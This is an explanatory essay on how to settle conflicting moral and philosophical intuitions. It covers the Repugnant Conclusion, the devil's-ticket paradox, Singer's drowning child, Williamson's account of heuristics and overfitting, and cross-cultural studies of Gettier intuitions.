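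Jan Narveson suggested that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. On this view, the Repugnant Conclusion is false. The huge population is worse for the people who would have had excellent lives, and it is not better for anyone else, because people have no welfare in a world where they do not exist. Huemer objects that, by the same reasoning, creating ten billion people who live in constant agony would not be worse if people alive now gained slightly. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, offers a similar but more elaborate theory and argues that it solves the paradox and avoids many of the standard objections.

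*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proves that some ranking of populations avoids both conclusions while satisfying standard conditions, such as that an outcome is better if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. The ranking has to violate a condition about adding people whose welfare is exactly 0. It must also violate Huemer's principle that things get better when everyone gains and people with good lives are added, because that principle and the conditions the ranking satisfies together entail the Repugnant Conclusion.

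More generally, *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* reports that several impossibility theorems prove that no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, or something worse, without violating some condition that most people find very convincing.

In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson question whether familiar theories avoid repugnance. They consider which lives we should add to those that already exist or have been lived. Suppose there have been a million people at 0. Adding a thousand people at 100 would bring the average to about 0.1, while adding a million people at 1 would bring it to 0.5. So even average utilitarianism implies that adding the million lives barely worth living is better.

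*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it entails the Repugnant Conclusion, that the paradox is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other features matter and may decide whether it is adequate. The statement does not endorse the conclusion, and its signatories disagree about why it should matter less. Some distrust the intuition, some think the huge population could never exist, and some think that "a life worth living" has no clear meaning. Their signatures are evidence that a good many specialists no longer treat the conclusion as a refutation of theories that entail it, though they are not an argument for that view.

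### A thousand trades with the devil

A conflict similar to Parfit's paradox arises for one person thinking about their own future, without the comparison between possible people that some readers will blame for his paradox. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a slightly smaller chance of working. Then he offers a hundred years with a slightly smaller chance again, and so on.

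Suppose each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by 1 per cent of its current value. (Beckstead and Thomas use a tenth of a per cent and 50,000 trades.) Each offer looks excellent. After 1,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years, and the chance that it works is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. You will almost certainly die tonight, and you gave up a certain year to get here.

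There are three options:

- *Timidity*: at some point you should refuse a trade, however large the new prize and however small the added risk.
- *Recklessness*: you should make all the trades, because for any certain good and any chance, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- *Non-transitivity*: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

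Timidity may not sound so bad when the prize is extra years of one's own life. Perhaps there is a limit to how good extra years can be, so somebody close to it has little to gain from ten times as many. But Francis points out in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, that timidity is much harder to accept when the prize is other people's lives. A slightly lower chance of saving ten times as many people seems clearly better, however many such trades one has already made.

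Beckstead and Thomas also have an argument for people who do not share that judgment. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine will be activated and save 1,000 people. A timid theory may imply that saving more people, no matter how many, would never justify reducing this chance to 9.9 per cent. Suppose we then redesign the machine so that, if activated, it saves 10,000 people 99 per cent of the time and 999 the rest of the time. That is surely an improvement, since at worst it saves one person fewer. A second redesign raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such redesigns, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Every step was an improvement, so by transitivity the last machine is better than the first, which the timid theory denies.

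Timidity can also make your choices depend on strangers whom you cannot affect. Suppose a timid theory implies that a 50.1 per cent chance of saving a million people is at least as good as a 50 per cent chance of saving any larger number. Somebody in another galaxy has a 50 per cent chance of saving a million people there, whatever you do. You can either create a 0.1 per cent chance that the stranger fails and you save a million people here, or save a trillion people here if the stranger succeeds. Counting everyone, the first option gives a 50.1 per cent chance of saving a million people, and the second gives a 50 per cent chance of saving a trillion and a million. So the theory implies that the second option is no better, although it gives you a 50 per cent chance of saving a trillion people and the first gives you only a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a million.

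Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that reckless theories also violate the general principle behind this argument, which is that we should be able to ignore what we can't affect. Only a restricted version of the principle favours recklessness.

Recklessness has its own strange consequence in the St Petersburg gamble, named after an eighteenth-century puzzle. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands tails, and you get 2ⁿ years of happy life, where n is the number of heads. The expected number of years is infinite, so a person who maximizes expected years should prefer the gamble to any finite number. But every possible result is finite, so if you play and win 1,024 years, by the same reasoning you should hand them back for another go, which will pay a single year half the time. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory has a problem of this kind unless it denies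 that one gamble is at least as good as another when it turns out at least as well no matter what happens. A reckless person will also usually prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward.

Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think it is fair to become more confident in that option, because they raise new problems only for the other two. The money pump applies here too. If you prefer the first ticket to the last, the devil can charge you to swap back and then start again.

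The quantities here are clearer than in Parfit's case. People may doubt whether welfare comes in exact amounts, but probability does, and it has no natural boundary between high and low at which a timid person could refuse to go on.

### The pond and the envelope

Moral beliefs about spending money can also conflict. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone thinks you must wade in and save the child, even if it ruins your clothes. Most people also think it isn't wrong to spend the same amount on clothes you don't need, although a charity could use the money to help save a child abroad.

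These verdicts contradict each other only if we assume that there is no morally important difference between the cases. Singer thought there was none. He argued that if you can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, you ought to do it, whether the person you would help is ten yards away or ten thousand miles away. He concluded that people in rich countries ought to give away far more than they do.

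The obvious differences between the two cases do not explain much. Many other people could also help the distant child, but Singer pointed out that you would still have to rescue the child in the pond if other people were standing around doing nothing. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Peter Unger described a driver who finds a man by the road who has badly injured his leg while trespassing. Taking him to hospital would save the leg, but his blood would do thousands of dollars of damage to the car's leather seats. People condemn the driver for leaving him there. They are lenient with someone who throws away a UNICEF appeal for a hundred dollars that would save many children's lives, although the cost is lower, the harm is greater and the victims are blameless.

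Frances Kamm, an American moral philosopher, thinks that distance does matter, and she tested this with two cases that differ only in distance. In one, many children are drowning in a pond near you, only you can help, and you can save one of them by putting the 500 dollars in your pocket into a machine that will scoop the child out. In the other, the pond is far away. Kamm judges that you have a stronger duty to the nearby child. In her view, people are entitled to give extra weight to their own lives and projects, and this entitlement comes with a special responsibility for what happens around them.

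Kamm's cases are better controlled than Singer's, but not everyone shares her judgment about them. Even if she is right, she has shown only that the duty to the nearby child is stronger. The duty to the distant child might still be strong enough to require us to give the 500 dollars, and Kamm does not claim that we owe distant people nothing.

Travis Timmerman found a more promising difference in *Sometimes there is Nothing Wrong with Letting a Child Drown* (2015). Singer's readers presumably imagine coming across a drowning child once in their lives at most, whereas there is always another child whom a donation could help. Timmerman imagines a woman called Lisa who passes hundreds of ponds on her way to the bank, each with a drowning child. Hackers take $200 from her account every five minutes until she gets there, and each rescue takes five minutes. This happens every day for the rest of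 her life. Timmerman thinks it is permissible for her, at some point in her life, to walk past a child and go into the bank rather than keep rescuing children until she has nothing left.

If that is right, the judgment that you must rescue a child from a single pond does not support a principle requiring you to give every time. People can consistently accept that judgment and think that you may sometimes keep your money. But most of us would also think that Lisa must rescue many children before she goes into the bank, so her story does little to justify never giving anything.

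### What an inconsistency proves

*Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* says the impossibility theorems seem to show that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. We can restore consistency by dropping one of the conflicting beliefs, so we need not conclude that no moral theory is justified, although the chapter says we may seem forced to. Mathematicians similarly gave up Frege's law V, which was inconsistent, without giving up on sets.

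When moral beliefs conflict, logic doesn't determine which one to drop. Huemer's version of the mere addition paradox involves four beliefs: that adding people with good lives while everyone else gains makes things better, that a more equal population with higher average and total welfare is better, that "better than" is transitive, and that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Any three are consistent, so dropping any one resolves the conflict. Philosophers also differ over which belief to drop in the case of the child drowning in a pond. Singer gives up the belief that we may keep our money, and Kamm gives up the belief that distance is morally irrelevant, but hardly anybody gives up the belief that we must save the child.

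An online survey, *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, asked people for their credences in claims like these. The median answers of 14 respondents were 0.855 for adding people, 0.90 for equality and 0.98 for transitivity. The doubts add up to 0.265, so, as with Merricks's three premises, someone with exactly these credences must have a credence of at least 0.735 in the conclusion to be coherent. The median answer of the six people who rated the conclusion was 0.275. The sample is tiny, and medians from different groups do not show that any one person was incoherent, but it is easy to imagine someone giving all four answers before doing the sum.

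Huemer grants that a Moorean reply to such an argument is sometimes rational, as it was with Zeno's arguments. He thinks the belief that the huge population is worse does not justify such a reply, because it conflicts with several other firm beliefs, has little support beyond the feeling that it is true, and is the kind of belief that people's known mistakes about large numbers would produce.

A Moorean has a weaker case here than with hands or tables, because people were certain they had hands before any philosopher asked, but hardly anyone had an opinion about populations at welfare 0.6. Some specialists who have thought about the conclusion for years do not find it incredible. According to Zuber and colleagues, Parfit himself wrote late in his career that it had been a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible.

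The premises can also be questioned. Knutsson, who thinks some theories of population are satisfactory, attributes the disagreement to differences in people's intuitions and background beliefs. For example, some of the theorems assume that enough happiness for some people can make up for the suffering of others. Readers who never believed this can accept the proof without giving up any of their beliefs. For everyone else, at least one belief that seems obvious is false, and it may be the belief that the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

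## Mental shortcuts behind intuitive errors

When beliefs that seem obvious contradict one another, it helps to know why each seems obvious. If one seems true only because of a mental habit that misleads people in that kind of case, it is the natural one to give up. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that many of the judgments philosophers test their theories against come from heuristics, which are fast, often unconscious rules of thumb that are usually right but fail in some conditions.

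In *Heuristics*, the first chapter of his book, Williamson gives the example of sniffing food to check whether it is still good. This is quicker than a laboratory test, but food can go bad without smelling bad. People know when they are sniffing, but they often don't notice when they use the heuristics that interest Williamson. The answer just seems true to them, and a philosopher may then call it an intuition. Such a heuristic can also give contradictory answers. When it does, some of the counterexamples it supplies must be mistaken (Williamson calls these "fool's gold"), and philosophers who trust them all may reject a true theory.

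### Steps too small to matter

Suppose Mary is in London and a man wolf-whistles at her. She walks one step closer and slaps him. The natural answer to where she is when she slaps him is London, but the story only places her there before the step, and if she was standing at the edge of the city, that step could have taken her out of it. Williamson thinks we answer by using what he calls the persistence heuristic, which is that small changes don't matter. Similarly, if you learn today who the president of Tajikistan is, you will give the same name tomorrow without checking whether he died in the night. We couldn't manage without this heuristic because we can't keep rechecking everything we know.

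Almost every step that starts in London ends in London. But if every step did, nobody could ever walk out of the city. The sorites paradox of the heap comes from applying the same rule again and again:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
2. For any number n, if n grains make a heap, then n − 1 grains make a heap.
3. So 9,999 grains make a heap, so 9,998 do, and so on.
4. So one grain makes a heap.

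To judge step 2, you imagine a heap, take away one grain and ask whether a heap is left. The change is tiny, so you answer yes whatever number you try. But the argument relies on step 2 for 9,999 different numbers, and it fails if step 2 is false for even one of them. If it is false for exactly one, someone who accepts every instance is right 99.99 per cent of the time and still concludes that a single grain is a heap.

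The argument that there are no tables works the same way, but adds atoms instead of removing grains. Its third premise, that one more atom never makes the difference, would seem true to anyone using the persistence heuristic, whether or not it is true.

People stop using the heuristic when something alerts them that it may fail. If you hear that John is rapidly going bald, for example, you may keep checking his scalp. Precise terms usually provide such a warning. Hardly anyone would accept that if n grains are at least 5,000 grains, then so are n − 1, because 5,000 immediately comes to mind as a counterexample. No number comes to mind for "heap", so people keep applying the heuristic, though they may feel more and more uneasy as the pile shrinks. Some philosophers have thought that step 2 is part of what "heap" means. Williamson replies that people apply the same rule to London, whether they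 think of its boundary as vague or exact, so the rule cannot come from the meanings of vague words.

### If it is even, it is a six

To decide whether a vase will break if John drops it, you probably suppose that he drops it and consider whether it breaks. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described this method in 1929, and Williamson calls it the suppositional heuristic. You judge "if A, C" by supposing A and judging C on that supposition. The heuristic is useful because it lets you be sure that the vase would break if John dropped it, even if you have no idea how likely he is to drop it.

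The heuristic also covers probabilities. Suppose someone has rolled a fair die out of sight. The probability that if the number is even, it is a six seems to be 1/3, because one of the three even numbers is six. In general, someone using the heuristic gives "if A, C" the same probability as C given A.

In 1976 David Lewis proved that this cannot be right for every A and C. Write P for probability and X for "if A, C". By the rules of probability,

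P(X) = P(X given C) × P(C) + P(X given not-C) × P(not-C).

Now use the heuristic to work out the two unknown terms. Once you have supposed C, supposing A as well leaves C certain, so P(X given C) is 1. Once you have supposed that C is false, supposing A as well leaves C impossible, so P(X given not-C) is 0. Therefore

P(X) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C).

If A is "the number is even" and C is "it is a six", this makes the probability of the conditional 1/6, the chance of a six. But the same heuristic gave 1/3. Lewis's argument, in the version Williamson uses, shows that the heuristic is consistent only if no three mutually exclusive possibilities all have some chance of being true, and a die roll has six such possibilities.

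Philosophers have looked for restrictions on the rule that would avoid the contradiction. Williamson thinks this is the wrong way to treat a heuristic, since people can use it quickly only because it has no such restrictions. He prefers to keep the simplest theory of what "if" means, the material conditional, on which "if A, C" is false when A is true and C is false, and true otherwise. On this theory, "If the number is even, it is a six" is true if the number is odd or a six, which has a probability of 2/3, so the intuitive answer of 1/3 is too low. An intuitive answer of this kind can never be too high, because the conditional is false only when A is true and C is false, and the probability of that is at most the probability that C is false given A.

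Williamson's theory of "if" has a consequence that sounds absurd. Mary has bought one of a million lottery tickets, and somebody says, "If Mary's ticket wins, it will lose." Most of us would give this conditional no chance of being true, because a winning ticket can't lose. On Williamson's theory its probability is 0.999999, because it is true as long as the ticket does not win. Many philosophers would regard this as a decisive counterexample. Williamson replies that our verdict comes from a heuristic that contradicts itself, so no theory of "if" could agree with all the heuristic's verdicts.

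Lewis's proof alone does not favour the material conditional, but Williamson offers some further support for it. People often accept a conditional because a reliable person told them, without supposing anything themselves. For example, one friend might see enough of the die to rule out two and four, and tell you that if the number is even, it is a six. Another might see only that it is not a six, and tell you that if it is even, it is not a six. You can believe them both and conclude that the number is odd. Judging by supposition alone, you could not accept both conditionals, because an even number can't both be and not be a six. If "if" is the material conditional, both friends told you the truth.

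Other philosophers conclude from Lewis's proof that conditionals are neither true nor false. On this view, the "probability" of a conditional is not the probability that it is true, so Lewis's first equation need not apply to it. These philosophers can agree that the remark about Mary's ticket is absurd, but they have to explain what you learned from your two friends if neither told you anything true.

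### Cricketers and scales

Heuristics for working out what other people believe can also lead to contradictions. Williamson imagines a man who doesn't realize that J. M. Brearley, a former lecturer, and Mike Brearley, a former captain of the England cricket team, are the same person. The man says that J. M. Brearley was once a professional philosopher and that Mike Brearley never was. If Brearley overhears this, he can report that the speaker believes Brearley was once a professional philosopher and also believes Brearley never was. Yet the speaker may be an excellent logician whose only mistake is thinking that Brearley is two people. Many philosophers have built elaborate theories of belief to deal with such cases. Williamson suspects that the problem lies in our ordinary habit of restating what people sincerely say in our own words and adding "he believes that".

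Talk of weighing reasons can also mislead us, because it suggests that each reason has a fixed weight and that we can add the weights up. Suppose someone draws a number at random from 1 to 12, and you have to bet on whether it is odd or even. A trustworthy informant tells you that it is 2, 4, 6 or 7, which is a good reason to bet on even. Another tells you that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12, which is an equally good reason. But only 7 is on both lists, so together the two reasons prove that the number is odd.

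One might reply that each report becomes a reason to bet on odd once you have heard the other. Williamson objects that this reply gives up the comparison with scales, because lumps of metal do not jump into the opposite pan when you add another lump. He adds that such mistakes can do harm. For example, a court that calculates a black woman's compensation by adding what she suffered for being black to what she suffered for being a woman may leave out part of the injustice.

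### A curve through every point

If some of the verdicts philosophers rely on are false, a theory that agrees with all of them is false too. *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, the second chapter of Williamson's book, compares building such a theory to overfitting, where scientists complicate a theory to match every data point, including the errors, and so make it explain less.

Suppose that a quantity y is always equal to x. A scientist who doesn't know this measures y when x is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gets 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4. The middle measurement is wrong. The curve

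y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/4

goes exactly through all five points, while the best-fitting straight line, y = x + 0.2, misses every one of them. But the line does far better at predicting new values:

| x | Correct value of y | Straight line | Curve through every point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 5.2 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.2 | 51 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.2 | 955 |

The line also helps the scientist find the mistake, because the middle measurement is 0.8 away from it and the others are only 0.2 away. The curve passes through every measurement, so none stands out. When new measurements don't fit the curve, she can add another term so that it passes through those too, but her next predictions are likely to be just as bad.

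A large enough set of judgments about cases will include some errors, even if the judgments are reliable. Suppose a theory of knowledge has to agree with 60 verdicts, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all 60 are true is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a theory that fits them all has at least a 95 per cent chance of being false.

Williamson sees overfitting in the search for a definition of knowledge that followed Gettier's paper. Philosophers answered each counterexample by adding a condition, and then somebody found a counterexample to the new definition. He compares this to astronomers who kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits to save the theory that everything goes round the earth. He thinks knowledge has no definition of the kind philosophers were looking for, so the original one was wrong too.

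Complicating a theory is sometimes worthwhile. Around 1960 Saul Kripke improved the logic of possibility and necessity by letting a sentence be true in some possible worlds and false in others. This made the theory more complicated, but linguists, computer scientists and economists soon found uses for it. Williamson admits that no formula determines when to stop adding complications, and that deciding takes experience and good judgment.

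### The last hair

A philosopher who expects some verdicts to be false has a reason to keep a good simple theory even when it conflicts with a few of them. Daniel Greco of Yale calls Williamson "a paradigmatic bullet biter" in his 2025 review of the book, and he explains the attitude further in his essay *Biting Bullets*. Bullet biters start from general principles and accept what follows from them, while particularists, as Roderick Chisholm called them, start from judgments about cases. Greco thinks the reason to bite bullets is that a theory flexible enough to fit any judgment explains none of them.

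Philosophers and economists often represent a person's beliefs as the set of possibilities she has not ruled out. Before she learns anything about the roll of a die, there are six possibilities, each with a probability of 1/6. If she learns that the number is prime, only 2, 3 and 5 remain, each with a probability of 1/3, and we can work out which bets she should accept. But this model implies that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which nobody does.

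Greco considers how to model a woman who is not sure which numbers are prime. We could give her twelve possibilities, two for each number, one in which it is prime and one in which it isn't. But that model doesn't predict whether she will bet on 4 after learning that the number is prime, unless we build the answer in. He thinks it is better to keep the simple model, which gets some of the data wrong but explains the rest.

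That is a good reason to use the simple model, but not to believe what it implies. Williamson himself points out that physicists model planets as points without concluding that planets have no size. But a philosopher who bites the bullet does believe the strange consequence, and Williamson believes his most famous one, that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

He argues for it as follows. Suppose, for simplicity, that baldness depends only on the number of hairs. A man with no hairs is bald, and a man with 100,000 is not. According to classical logic, for every number in between, it is either true or false that a man with that many hairs is bald. So, counting up from 0, we must reach a first number for which it is false. Greco suggests 32,207 as a joke, since on Williamson's view nobody can know the number.

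To avoid this conclusion, some philosophers change the logic, for example by saying that "he is bald" can be neither true nor false, or true to degree 0.6. Williamson objects that these logics are weaker or more complicated than classical logic, which mathematicians have relied on in proofs for 2,500 years. He also thinks these philosophers have trusted the data too easily. The persistence heuristic would make an exact boundary seem absurd even if there were one, so this apparent absurdity is only weak evidence against it.

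The comparison with overfitting works less well here, as Williamson partly admits. The curve through every point made bold predictions that were wrong. A logic that merely drops a classical principle makes fewer claims, so it is less informative but no more likely to contain a falsehood. Williamson says that a physicist who abandoned a general law without offering another would look defeatist. That may be true, but the physicist could still be right that the law is false.

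### What it takes to blame a heuristic

Any philosopher with an awkward counterexample could say that some heuristic must have produced it. A utilitarian could say this about the surgeon, without having discovered anything about how people think. Williamson sees the danger and sets out what a defender of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief would have to do to dismiss Gettier's cases in this way:

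- Say which heuristic is responsible.
- Give independent evidence that people use it.
- Show that it leads to the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge.
- Explain why the word "know" still refers to justified true belief, and not to something that Smith really does lack.

He knows of no promising attempt to do any of these. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it. If nearly everyone refuses to say that Smith knows, that is some reason to think that "know" refers to something he lacks. The requirement is easier to meet for "heap", because the persistence heuristic leads to contradictions and no meaning could make all its verdicts true. Blaming a heuristic is therefore most convincing when its verdicts contradict each other. The utilitarian would need to find a heuristic like this behind the verdict about the surgeon.

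A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025) thinks Williamson goes too far even about language. The reader grants that speakers make slips, which we recognize because they differ from how competent speakers normally talk. But Williamson treats a regular pattern in competent speech as the mistake, when a theory of meaning ought to explain that pattern. The reader is less confident that this objection applies to metaphysics, where intuitions are harder to replicate among people with no stake in a theory. If that is right, the objection counts more against Williamson's theory of "if" than against using the persistence heuristic to defend tables. Williamson's answer is that the pattern is inconsistent, and that his theory fits how people reason in mathematics and pass conditionals on to one another.

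One may also suspect that Williamson keeps his theories of meaning simple by making his psychology complicated. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, where he replies to Kit Fine and Harvey Lederman, he denies this about his theory of belief reports. He argues that everyone has to guess what others believe from what they say and do, so we need heuristics for this whatever "believe" means. That is a fair reply for this case, but a philosopher who invented a new heuristic for each counterexample would be overfitting too.

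### Whether the simpler theory is more likely to be true

People find simple theories easier to understand and often more beautiful. Elliott Sober's book on Ockham's razor addresses the harder problem of why a theory's simplicity should have any bearing on what the world is like. Williamson follows Sober and Malcolm Forster's 1994 answer that complicated theories tend to fit the errors in the data and so predict badly. When philosophers questioned him about this at a meeting recorded in *Book Discussion* (Williamson, Berčić and colleagues, 2025), he imagined a theory on which general relativity is correct everywhere except in Oxford on Christmas Day 1983, when Newton's physics applied. No scientist would spend time on that theory, even before looking at the evidence.

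The answer works best when errors are random. If the scientist measured y again at x = 2, she would probably get 2 and see that the bump in her curve was a mistake. But if her instrument always reads one too high at that point, every repetition will seem to confirm the bump. A heuristic that everyone shares is like the faulty instrument, because a thousand more people asked about the heap would make the same mistake. A complicated theory that fits this mistake could keep predicting people's verdicts very well. Williamson similarly says that an AI program trained on many human verdicts might learn to predict new ones, but it would not show which of them are true.

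In philosophy, then, bad predictions may not expose an overfitted theory as they do in science. They did expose the definitions of knowledge, which kept failing on new cases. With heaps and conditionals, we have to find the error by working out which heuristic caused it, and we can't do that just by preferring simpler theories. In its call for papers for a special issue on the book, the philosophy journal Argumenta asked contributors how a statistical notion like overfitting can make sense in philosophy at all.

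It can also be hard to say which theory is simpler. Scientists often count a theory's adjustable numbers, but Williamson points out that a rapidly oscillating wave with only three can pass through points that also lie on a much plainer curve with four. Fine suggested that his theory of meaning adds nothing adjustable, because the world fixes the extra element, as it does the speed of light. Williamson replied that while nobody knows a constant's value, theorists can still vary their guesses about it to fit awkward data.

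An opponent could say the same about his exact boundaries, since he has to accept an unknown boundary for every vague word. He can answer that he never adjusts these boundaries to fit anything, but they don't help him predict anything either. A reader of *Biting Bullets* complains that a precise fact nobody can know is as useless as a theory that fits everything.

Someone who agrees that the complicated theories are overfitted may still not want to believe the simple one. Another comment on Leiter Reports describes a geometer who knows only Euclid's geometry and doubts his axiom about parallel lines. She has no other plausible geometry, so she might reasonably suspend judgment until she has worked one out. (Nineteenth-century mathematicians did work out geometries without the axiom, and Einstein used one in his theory of gravity.)

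Williamson, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, says that scientists are right to keep working with a theory that faces some unexplained results until they have a better one. This is sensible advice about what to work on, but it does not settle how confident to be in the theory. A scientist can work with the best theory available and still be well under 50% confident that it is true.

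### Whether people use these heuristics

Williamson accepts that it is up to psychologists to find out which heuristics people use, and says he aims to state his hypotheses clearly enough to test. Psychologists have found a good deal of support for the suppositional heuristic in how people judge conditionals, but for the persistence heuristic he relies mainly on everyday examples like Mary's step and on the argument that people could hardly get by without it.

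In *Book Discussion*, Boran Berčić of the University of Rijeka questioned whether the intuition behind the paradox of the heap, that removing one grain makes no difference, works like a visual illusion. When he explains the paradox, many people readily switch to talking about degrees. They say that a heap is 0.999999 of a heap after losing one grain and 0.999998 after losing another, so they seem to think that small changes do matter a little. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, nobody can stop seeing one line as longer than the other.

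Williamson replied that the illusion comes from the visual system, which people cannot control, while they have much more control over the heuristics they use in reasoning. That explains how people could give up the persistence heuristic when they foresee a problem, but it doesn't show that they were using it before. Psychologists could test this by asking people about removing a single grain, before mentioning any paradox, and seeing whether they call what is left a heap or already talk about degrees. They could also check whether the people who are quickest to say that Mary is still in London are the most inclined to accept that one grain never makes a difference.

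## Whether intuitions vary with culture and wording

When philosophers report what "we" would say about a case, they have mostly meant themselves and their colleagues at Western universities. Around 2000 some of them began to ask other people. Their field, experimental philosophy, studies philosophical judgments by surveys and experiments, and its early results suggested that the verdict on a case could depend on who was judging it and how the question was put. Critics of intuition turned this into an argument:

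1. People from different groups, or people who read the same case in different words, give different verdicts on it.
2. The group or the wording has no bearing on which verdict is true.
3. So many of these verdicts are false.
4. If many of a source's verdicts on some kind of question are false, nobody should rely on it there without independent support.

Suppose that 70 per cent of people say Gettier's Smith lacks knowledge and 30 per cent say he has it. If there is one right answer, either 70 or 30 per cent of them are right. With an even split, half are wrong whatever the answer is. Disagreement therefore limits how reliable people's intuitions about a case can be, but agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum reliability, because people who all agree could all be wrong.

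This limit depends only on the overall split. If one country splits 90–10 and another of the same size splits 50–50, the total is 70–30, just as it would be if both split 70–30. A difference between countries still matters because it suggests that upbringing is producing the verdicts, and upbringing may have nothing to do with what knowledge is.

The argument can fail at step 2. If the words used to translate "know" mean slightly different things in two languages, speakers of both may be right.

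### The wrong Mary Jones

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that verdicts on Gettier cases differ between cultures. In one case, Bob believes his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He does not know that the Buick has been stolen and that she has replaced it with another American car. Most of the Western students said Bob only believes she drives an American car, while most of those with East Asian or South Asian backgrounds said he really knows it. The paper provoked a long debate about whether philosophers had been studying knowledge or only their own culture's idea of it.

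The result did not hold up. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) lists several later studies that contradict it. In one of them, Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the car story and found no cultural difference.

*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017), by Machery, Stich and colleagues, reported the largest test. Stich had co-written the original paper with two others. The team recruited 2,838 people at 24 sites, working in 17 languages. Everyone read about Paul Jones, whose wife Mary had not come home from work. Paul rang the local hospitals, and one told him that it had admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient was a different Mary Jones, but Paul's wife had had a heart attack and was in another hospital. So Paul had a true belief that his wife was in hospital, and good reason for it.

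The researchers excluded people who were under 18, misunderstood the story or thought Paul's belief unjustified, which left 2,230 participants. They asked about knowledge in two ways. The first was a yes-or-no question about whether Paul knew "whether or not his wife was hospitalized". The second offered a choice between saying that Paul knew she was hospitalized and saying that he thought he knew it but did not actually know.

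On the second question, a clear majority at 23 of the 24 sites, usually between 70 and 90 per cent, denied that Paul knew. So did three quarters of the Nasa, a non-industrialized indigenous people in Colombia. The exception was a group of Bedouins in Israel, but Machery and colleagues advise caution about that result because the group had only 21 people.

The first question produced much less agreement. Clear majorities denied that Paul knew in Portugal, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, China and South Korea, but said that he did in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and among the Bedouins. At the other sites, chance could explain the difference from an even split, though Mexico and Hong Kong were borderline. The researchers found no geographical or linguistic pattern.

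They put more weight on the second question because people sometimes use "know" to mean "feel certain", and Paul did feel certain. That is a good reason, but the second question also has a weakness. Paul was mistaken about which hospital his wife was in and about who the patient was, so someone who picks "he thought he knew" may be thinking of those mistakes rather than his true belief that she was in a hospital. The survey also had no story in which a person plainly knows something, so it cannot show how many people would have chosen the same answer there. An earlier study in the United States, Japan, Brazil and India included such a story, and people in all four countries treated Gettier cases differently from it.

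Some differences between sites remained even on the second question. After adjustment for age, personality and other factors, the odds of denying knowledge were about three and a half times as high in the United Kingdom as in France, and nearly six times as high in China. Most people in France also denied knowledge, so these sites differed in the size of the majority.

Reflective people were more likely to agree with philosophers. People who got all three questions right on the Cognitive Reflection Test (which includes the bat and the ball) had about twice the odds of denying knowledge on the first question about knowledge, and 2.7 times the odds on the second, compared with people who got none right. If half of the lowest scorers deny that Paul knows, twice the odds means that two thirds of the top scorers do. Machery and colleagues suggest that people who say Paul knows are making a slip,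 as readers do when they first reject "The old man the boat" as ungrammatical because they miss that "man" is the verb. Earlier studies, including one with a story about a clock, found no effect of reflection.

Personality also made a difference. The more conscientious people were, the less likely they were to deny that Paul knew. The researchers calculate that if 80 per cent of the least conscientious people deny it, about 60 per cent of the most conscientious do. Men and women gave the same answers.

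### Thirty studies against a hundred

Joshua Knobe, a philosopher and psychologist at Yale, expected experiments to show that philosophical intuitions vary a great deal. By 2019 he had concluded that they are surprisingly stable, and he cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused him of cherry-picking and listed 100 studies that had found differences, with a total of more than 40 million participants. (One enormous online study supplies over 39 million of them.)

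The longer list doesn't settle the matter. Stich and Machery included a study only if it had found a difference, so their list can't show how often studies find one. They also don't give the size of the differences, and in a large enough sample a difference of one or two percentage points can be statistically significant. They count personality, reflectiveness, working memory and philosophical training as demographic features. The hospital study is on their list because of its results on personality, age and reflection, although Knobe regards it as a fine example of agreement between cultures. The list also includes Kim and Yuan's paper, with a reference to one of its footnotes, although the paper's title begins "No cross-cultural differences".

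Knobe accepts in his reply, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, that personality and reflectiveness affect some verdicts, and that professional philosophers' verdicts often differ from other people's. But he argues that even studies that find differences often show more similarity than anyone had reason to expect. In one, more than 2,000 people in 19 countries considered a disagreement about whether something is beautiful. The proportion giving each answer varied by region, but in every region the least popular answer was that one person is right and the other wrong.

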